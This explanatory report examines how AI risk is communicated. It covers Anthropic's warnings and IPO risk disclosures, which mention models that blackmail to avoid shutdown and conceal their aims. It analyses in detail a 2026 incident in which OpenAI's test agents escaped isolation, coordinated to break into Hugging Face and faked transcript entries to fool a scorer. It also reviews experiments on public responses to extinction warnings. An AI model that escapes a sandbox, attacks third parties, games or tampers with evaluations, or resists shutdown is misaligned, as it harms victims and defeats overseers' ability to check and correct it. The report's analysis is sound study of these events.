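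Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had defended the blackmail study, soon replied publicly that Coxon's account of his colleagues was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, that is, to make systems far more capable than people do what people intend. That admission would make poor marketing, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's staff invented their fears to sell software, though a company can still make commercial use of fears its staff sincerely hold.

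Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, within a week of the resignation. He called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He also warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. It had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for the offering on 1 June, before the essay and Coxon's posts.

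The share sale gives readers a reason for caution, but it is hard to tell which way it might have swayed the essay, since talk of immense power might attract investors and talk of slowing down might put them off. The essay's proposals are easier to weigh one at a time. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, and that promise carries risks because outsiders with access to its work could embarrass it. It made slower progress conditional on others agreeing, so it gives up nothing until they do. Coxon, by contrast, lost money by speaking, whether or not anyone followed him.

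### What airlines leave out of their advertisements

Altman's objection assumes that frightening people helps to sell AI. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues nearly the reverse. Airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it reminds passengers that planes crash. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s they were already avoiding pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino argues that by constantly presenting Anthropic as the safe company, Amodei implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe.

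Gioino cites polls to show that the public is uneasy. In a Gallup survey, nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, and in a Quinnipiac poll more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. The polls cannot show that warnings from AI companies caused this unease. Amodei blames the industry for not delivering enough of the benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases. People may also have formed their views from using AI, or from worry about their jobs.

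The marketing objection and the airline comparison imply opposite effects on sales, and each may be right about a different audience. A bank that buys security software wants to hear about threats, and Gioino acknowledges that a reputation for caution has reassured Anthropic's corporate customers. Members of the public, however, are not buying anything and may just conclude that AI is dangerous. If so, Anthropic benefits from its warnings while its competitors share the damage to AI's reputation, which would explain Altman's irritation.

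The comparison with airlines is weakest as an argument for saying nothing about the dangers. Airlines can leave safety out of their advertisements without depriving passengers of anything, because regulators certify their aircraft, public investigators examine every crash and the law requires a briefing before take-off. AI has no comparable system, so a company that stopped mentioning the dangers would be withholding information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. The airlines' experience is a good reason to keep warnings out of slogans, but not out of system cards.

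### The same risks, written for investors

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to list the risks to its investors. In September, shortly after Coxon resigned, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how lawyers would word the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Anthropic answered on 26 October, when it made public the prospectus in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

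Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO prospectus, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX's risk factors filled 38 of more than 250 pages. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. It also said that models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation or reputational harm and "adversely affect our business". The prospectus also lists blackmail as something a model might do to avoid being shut down, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes. Anthropic had called such behaviour rare and difficult to elicit in the Opus 4 system card.

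Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, called the prospectus's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the same document played the danger down "quite a lot". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complains that existential risk appears only briefly, in the passive voice. They disagree mainly because Nolan compared the prospectus with those of other companies, which list risks like competition and the economy, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. One of them, Hubinger, had written "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", whereas the prospectus attributes the warning to researchers and policymakers, according to a Politico report relayed in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

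A warning in a signed legal document may be no more candid than one in an essay. The State of AI argued before the filing that talk of extinction had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic, and that this would change once officers and directors had to sign. Those who sign can be liable for false statements and for leaving out important facts. But an unnecessary warning seldom gets anyone sued, so lawyers have every reason to include any danger they can think of. A general risk factor would appear whether or not the company believed in it, so including it is little evidence that the company did (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

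Specific admissions are stronger evidence than general warnings. Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The statement about concealment describes something Anthropic has observed, so a court could establish that it was false, unlike a claim about what AI "could" do.

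The prospectus also presents a catastrophe as a harm to shareholders, where an essay would focus on the people who die in it. This is a strong case of emphasis framing, though the form requires it because a prospectus is meant to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that risks to the public receive little attention and proposes a second prospectus for everyone else. System cards already give the public some of this information, but without the same legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, forbids large AI developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year.

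## Several reports of one event, the Hugging Face break-in

When Anthropic withheld Mythos, outsiders had to judge a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, so the victim had its own records and outside investigators had evidence to examine. The published accounts agree on most of the facts but leave different impressions because they cover different dates, count different things and answer different questions.

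An AI agent is a model that can run programs and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. On 7 July OpenAI restarted tests of its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI can attack software. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. By the next day, agents had reached the internet and were leaving each other messages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

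Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an "attacker" and a "campaign", and reports that the company had informed law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their own network, and on 20 July they connected it to the break-in and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

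The vocabulary changed once OpenAI's models were identified as the attacker. OpenAI (2026) headed its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which mentions a partnership and a test but not a break-in. The text was blunter, calling the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Some of this change reflects new information. Hugging Face had less reason to fear how the stolen credentials would be used once it knew that the break-in came from a test that had gone wrong rather than from an unknown criminal.

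Axios drew three lessons from the break-in in under six weeks, as its attention moved from the technology to the people in charge of it. On 20 July, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the event as a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking. A day later, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) called it a sign that capable models can be dangerous even in tests for defensive purposes. On 26 August, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on what OpenAI had missed.

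### The reports of 26 August

Reports from two investigations came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* drew on the company's own records and advice from the security firm CrowdStrike. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research jointly wrote the other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) published a short summary under the same title on Redwood's site the next day.

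| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What happened, why did safeguards fail, and how can OpenAI prevent a repeat? | What did the agents do, and for what reasons, between 26 June and 13 July? |
| Words for the agents' conduct | "Unintended", "reward hacking", "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" | A coordinated "hack" and "attack" that grew out of efforts to "cheat" |
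| Cause named | Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, after training that had rewarded some cheating | Impossible tasks, a way to communicate and a mistaken belief about the scoring, with training outside its scope |
| Remedy implied | Better containment, monitoring, alignment training and incident response | Early access for independent investigators |

The joint report's scope limited its conclusions. OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed to leave out the effectiveness of its safeguards, its response and its planned remedies. OpenAI also added one of the seven questions, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. Wijk and colleagues found good evidence that it had, but because they were not investigating training, their report explains more about the test than about how the models came to behave this way. OpenAI could remove non-public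 information, but the investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. They took no payment from the company.

The end date also mattered. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents running a different internal model, from the same family as the soon-to-be-released Astra, regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. On 28 July OpenAI had written that "no models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The statement was accurate, but it covered neither the 19 July episode nor GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the break-in and was already on sale.

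OpenAI's own documents also differ in emphasis. The technical report places the break-in during "routine testing" and later calls it an "outlier scenario", while the company's blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls it a "warning shot" for the world. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post says they "should have", and only that wording acknowledges a failing. The signals were substantial. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, another alert led staff to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it.

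OpenAI supported its remedies with experiments run after the incident. The models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Without the starting rate, readers cannot tell how many attacks would remain. If half of all agents had attacked before, a hundredfold drop would still leave one in 200, or 100 agents in a test of 20,000.

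METR wanted outsiders to investigate more than it had been able to. The Decoder reports that METR called for independent work on root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) had already quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case.

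Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable models, recommended that defenders keep one ready, because commercial models had refused to analyse the attack data. OpenAI encouraged defenders to apply for access to its own models. Each organisation's advice suited its existing work, which is a reason to check the advice but does not make it wrong.

### Stealing the answers or deceiving the examiner

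In each ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, by using one specified flaw in a program. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

In July, OpenAI explained the break-in as an attempt to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly looking for clues to how they could fool an automated scorer they expected to face. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw.

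The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks days earlier by submitting the flag they already had. OpenAI's blog post also says that many agents continued after they had the flag because of their reasoning about the scorer, while its technical report mostly describes a search for solutions.

The evidence for the agents' motives is weaker than confident retellings suggest. An AI classifier read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and an agent could be marked for both. It labeled the scorer as the main interest for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these results carefully, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one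 of the two models involved in the break-in, for such analysis. A journalist could accurately report either the 97 or the 89, and readers would get a different idea of why the agents attacked.

An attempt to understand the scorer can sound milder than theft. The agents were like a student who already has the answers but breaks into an office to read a marking scheme that doesn't exist. They showed little interest in Hugging Face's data beyond what would help them pass the test or gain further access.

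It can also sound worse, because an agent that learns to deceive the scorer can pass any test, not just the one whose answers it stole. Developers rely on scorers and transcripts to find out whether a model is safe. At least 20% of the agents studied were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all the fakes the investigators found were small trials. The agents' written reasoning was almost always about fooling the automated scorer and very rarely about fooling people. The more worrying interpretation still seems better supported, since a method that deceives a scorer may also deceive a person who reads the same record, whatever the agent's purpose.

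OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two reports are hard to reconcile, though both can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts. A reader who saw only OpenAI's sentence would probably conclude that the tampering had failed.

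Later corrections can also change the emphasis. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach noticed that an edit to a published account of the incident replaced strong wording about answer keys with a more cautious statement. He did not consider such changes a failure of public reporting, provided the correction was dated.

### Rogue, accidental or familiar

On 22 July the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI's announcement had not used the word "rogue". Fortune (2026) had also predicted alarm about models "going rogue" on 21 July. The word suggests an agent that has abandoned its orders for its own aims. These agents broke their instructions about method but were still pursuing a high score, so "rogue" describes their conduct better than their goal.

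Other descriptions made the event seem more innocent than it was. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who had helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira was describing how cautiously it explored the systems, which is compatible with a deliberate break-in. The transcripts later showed that agents often recognised they were outside the limits of the task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Agents considered alerting a human in three to six cases, but did not do so in any of them.

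Security specialists paid less attention to motive. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) called it the "first publicly documented autonomous AI attack". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* described the attacker's speed and autonomy as new but its methods as familiar, and recommended established precautions such as isolating code and limiting what each credential can do. Willison (2026) filed the story under "accidental cyberattacks". OpenAI did not intend an attack, but "accidental" is a poor description of the agents' behaviour, since hundreds of them worked for days to get in.

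In Washington the main issue was the company's responsibility. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe of OpenAI over the break-in, according to Axios. On 30 September Reuters reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, had confirmed an investigation of several AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, though readers could easily take it as a response.

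### One model, 700 agents or 1,200

A single model can run as many separate agents at once, so accounts of the same event can give very different numbers of attackers.

| Figure | What it counts | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One | "An OpenAI model", in the Cloud Security Alliance's summary | A lone escape |
| Two | Models whose agents took part | A fault in particular products |
| About 700 | Agents that joined the attack | An organised force |
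| About 1,200 | Agents that used the message board | A wider breakdown of isolation |
| Over 17,000 | Recorded events in Hugging Face's log | An attack at machine speed |
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in the tests | Misconduct by a small minority |

Wijk and colleagues gave both agent counts, 1,200 and 700. AFP's headline used "nearly 700", the smaller figure, which covers the more serious conduct. The main text of OpenAI's technical report describes the damage but gives no number of agents. It reports that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

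Of the 1,200 agents on the board, 700 (58%) joined the attack. Many of the other 500 never had to choose whether to join, because their runs ended before the attack began. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase, over 90% quickly joined. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, to take a round number, the attackers were only 3.5% of the total, but most of the other agents never found the board.

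As in the blackmail test, the rate depends on the situation. The 3.5% would describe how often an agent ended up attacking in that set of tests, and the 90% describes what agents did once they had found the board and the attack was under way. A company needs the first figure to judge whether isolation will keep its agents from attacking, but the second is far more informative about how they behave when isolation fails.

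### When a company tells

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. According to the Anadolu Agency, the tests went back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. At least some of these incidents therefore probably happened before the Hugging Face break-in. "First publicly documented" refers to the order of disclosure, which readers can easily mistake for the order of events.

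Anthropic may have announced the breaches when it did because a competitor's failure had prompted it to check its records. People tend to find organisations more credible when they reveal their own bad news. The timing may also have been convenient, because attention was still on a larger break-in at OpenAI. Judging between these explanations requires knowing when Anthropic discovered each breach and how soon it told the affected organisations.

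Those dates are known more precisely for a case involving OpenAI and Australia. OpenAI learned in August that its AI had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later. OpenAI later admitted that its response had fallen short. In its technical report of 26 August, it had promised clearer rules for responding to such incidents, including who would decide about notifying those affected. It may already have known about the Medicare access when it made that promise.

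In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had told the victim on the day it made the connection and the public a day later. That speed is weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because Hugging Face had already published an account, informed law enforcement and begun tracing the attacker, so even a company that preferred secrecy might have come forward. Delay also changes how people understand a report. If the news of the Medicare access had come out in August, it would have been mainly about what an AI had done, but by September it was also about what OpenAI had not disclosed.

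### What the break-in is a sample of

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. The agents copied a limited amount of private data, and the company had to rebuild some machines and replace credentials. This direct damage was small compared with that of large data breaches, but the break-in's signal value, as a sign of larger risks to come, was much greater. OpenAI's descriptions of the event as an outlier and as a warning shot imply opposite judgments of that value, because an outlier is weak evidence of what usually happens, while a warning shot is supposed to show what is coming.

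The break-in is a good guide to future events only if the conditions behind it are likely to recur. The agents ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the break-in is weak evidence about ordinary use of ChatGPT. But AI companies routinely test powerful models with safeguards off to measure their full ability. Agents had also used message boards during training since May, and when OpenAI rebuilt the system and wiped the board in early July, the agents created a new one within days. These repeats are not independent evidence about AI in general, because the main model had trained while an earlier board existed and may have learned the habit there. Anthropic's disclosure adds more evidence because it came from another company with different models, but its tests were set up incorrectly, so the causes may differ.

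AI companies run huge numbers of agents and seldom report tests in which nothing happened, so anyone who judges the frequency of break-ins from the news will probably overestimate it. But one case is enough to prove that agents can coordinate an attack that no person ordered.

Readers can also go wrong by counting one event several times. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI companies cannot control their most capable agents, and considers a break-in like this three times as likely if that is true than if it is false. Her odds should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25%. If she treats the disclosures of 16 and 21 July and the two reports of 26 August as four separate pieces of evidence, she multiplies her odds by three for each one and reaches 90%. The August reports did contain new evidence, such as the coordination among hundreds of agents, which might justify a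 likelihood ratio higher than three. That ratio should replace the July one, because multiplying the two would count the same break-in twice.

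## Warnings of extinction and warnings of present harm, tested on the public

The best-known warning about AI, unlike the reports on the Hugging Face break-in, does not mention a specific event or specific models. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

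The statement makes a claim about policy but gives no probability of extinction, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. Research on how the public responds to such warnings covers at least four things: what people believe about a danger, how much they worry about it, which policies they support and what they do. These responses often do not occur together. A smoker may believe that cigarettes kill, worry about it, vote for a higher tobacco tax and still smoke. Much of the argument over whether extinction warnings work comes from treating one of the four responses as a measure of another.

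### The distraction objection

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who share its view argue that speculation about future systems draws attention away from people AI has already harmed through biased decisions, deepfake pornography or misinformation. They also argue that this shift in attention suits technology companies.

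A UK House of Lords committee took a milder position. It could not rule out catastrophe, but it thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* relays the committee's view and, on behalf of the global South, accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It mentions the misinformation campaigns Kenya has already experienced.

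People on the other side reply that nobody has to choose between the two kinds of risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks why we shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. His title refers to the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that rule, critics would have to show that extinction is extremely improbable, not just call it speculative.

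The two sides disagree mainly about whether attention to one danger takes attention away from another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the objection to extinction warnings holds only if they have turned politicians towards the distant future and thereby reduced efforts against present harms. The paper finds that attention to present harms has held steady or grown, and judges the objection "largely unsupported". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because attention to everything about AI grew after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

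### Extinction headlines and present harms

An experiment can supply the missing comparison, at least for individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiments between February and June 2024.

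The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

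| Belief after reading extinction headlines | Study | Scale | Change from control group | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI is capable of immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
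| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and they adjusted their P-values for the number of tests. Without this adjustment, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four "significant" results by chance.

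The extinction headlines raised the belief that AI could cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If anything, they also raised the belief that it could cause immediate harm. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the distraction objection, and it narrowly misses the threshold. Study 3 asked more people about the same thing and found a slight rise. Working back from its P-value, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely. (The studies were not exact repeats. In Study 2 participants rated one statement of each kind, and in Study 3 they rated all of them.)

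All of these ratings measure beliefs, although Hoes and Gilardi often describe them as concern. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* goes further, with a picture caption saying that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival. People can think job losses more likely than extinction without fearing them more. Participants also gave existential and immediate risks about the same score for impact, which is hard to take literally because a ten-point scale can't show that one outcome would be a thousand times worse than another.

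The experiments also lasted only minutes, whereas the critics are worried about the effects of years of news coverage on institutions as well as readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the Zurich result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a parliamentary committee that devotes an afternoon to superintelligence can't use the same afternoon to discuss biased hiring software. Records of hearings and budgets would test the objection about institutions better than any survey.

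### What a ranking of messages can show

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling.

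Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and those about mental health and inequality scored lower. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Forced choices are useful because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks, but the resulting scores are purely relative. Suppose researchers showed four messages to separate groups of 1,000 people, showed nothing to a fifth group, and counted who signed a petition. The invented figures below show three possible results.

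| Message | Rank in forced choices | Signatures if all messages work | Signatures if hardly any work | Signatures if extinction backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not ranked | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Jobs | 1 | 200 | 53 | 60 |
| Children | 2 | 180 | 52 | 57 |
| Weapons | 3 | 140 | 51 | 53 |
| Extinction | 4 | 120 | 50 | 30 |

The ranking is the same in all three cases. In the first, the extinction message more than doubles the number of signatures but still does worse in every comparison. In the last, it discourages people from signing. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that read no message, so their test can't distinguish these cases. It supports the advice to lead with jobs when there is room for only one message, but not their broader conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme".

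An average can also hide a minority. If one American adult in 20 found extinction the most compelling subject and the rest found it the least compelling, it would rank last, but that minority would number more than 12 million people. A movement may need only a small number of such people to start. Trippenbach and colleagues write that early warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves to act, and they treat such people as unusual.

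Each theme's score also rests on only three messages. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Respondents chose the other two messages in that theme as most compelling about as often as least compelling. People were also guessing what would move them, and their guesses may not predict what they would do. In the paper's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

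The researchers openly want the public to press for regulation. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They believe that AI could cause human extinction. They plan to build public support around everyday harms, then use it to push for rules, such as compulsory testing and independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit the plan may get no further than measures like parental controls for chatbots.

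This aim explains why they measured motivation and not understanding. It isn't a reason to think they rigged the test, since people who fear extinction would hardly have welcomed a low score for it. Their strategy, emphasis framing, carries a risk that the test couldn't measure. Someone who joins a campaign about jobs may trust its organisers less after learning that they were mainly worried about extinction.

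### Fearful, hopeful and vivid articles

To study the effect of tone, a master's student at the University of Oxford, who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna, assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. Every article explained that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the dangers, one on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

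The fearful article had the strongest effect on beliefs. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk as "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The fearful article also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they found it more credible and came away thinking that regulation would work, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. According to an automatic summary on the forum, which left out that caveat, hope creates greater support for regulation.

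Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were also somewhat more inclined than the control group to look for more information and talk about the risks, though these were only intentions. Johanna asks readers to be cautious with the unpublished dissertation because it tested many things without firm hypotheses. There was also only one article per tone, so some other feature of an article may have made the difference. The dissertation is still better evidence than the forced-choice test on whether an extinction warning has any effect, because it used random assignment and a control group.

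Another experiment, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, compared stories about a single victim with statistical accounts of the same risk. The risks were biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Worry rose after every account, but it rose more after the stories about one person, which readers also found more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only hypothetical one.

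That detail complicates the advice to avoid writing about catastrophe because it is abstract. A writer can make a future catastrophe concrete by describing one person in it, but the story won't show how likely the catastrophe is. It may also do little to change views on policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) had people use an AI system to create personalised stories about the consequences of policy decisions. In one of its studies, on science funding, 13% of responses about the story's failures said it focused on a personal predicament instead of the policy. Earlier framing research likewise found that accounts of individual cases may leave attitudes towards the wider system unchanged.

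### An evening at Harvard

An hour with someone who is sure of the danger is far stronger exposure than a headline or an article. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After he had talked for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's survey answers from before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

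The survey asked respondents twice how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but 61% of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times, and the average rose by only about 6 points.

The median exaggerates the change because people chose between ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. With 89 people, the median is the 45th-lowest answer. If 46 people choose 40–60% or lower, the median is 50%. If two of them move up to 60–80%, the median rises to 70%.

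Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Kestin and Soares calculate that this pattern is 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up at the observed rate than if they were equally likely to move either way, so chance is a poor explanation. But without a control group, the data can't show how much of the shift came from the argument and how much from the social pressure of hearing an author make his case and then answering the same question again. Soares also had an interest in the result, as both the speaker and an author of the study.

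Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Reasonable people would show this pattern, since those who already know the arguments learn little from hearing them again. But the pattern would also appear if newcomers were easier to sway.

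The audience was unusual even before the talk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% to a similar question that did not assume development would go unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed with the wording of the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. This left little room for the talk to change views on policy, and agreement rose only to 96% afterwards.

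### Fear and the ability to act

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction did poorly partly because people shut out thoughts of death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause deep anxiety and that people defend themselves by holding more tightly to their existing view of the world. They suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with a warning of extinction, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

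Health researchers have spent decades studying messages designed to frighten people, known as fear appeals. In a widely used model that Kim Witte proposed in 1992, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they consider whether anything would reduce the danger and whether they could do it. Those who think they can act try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

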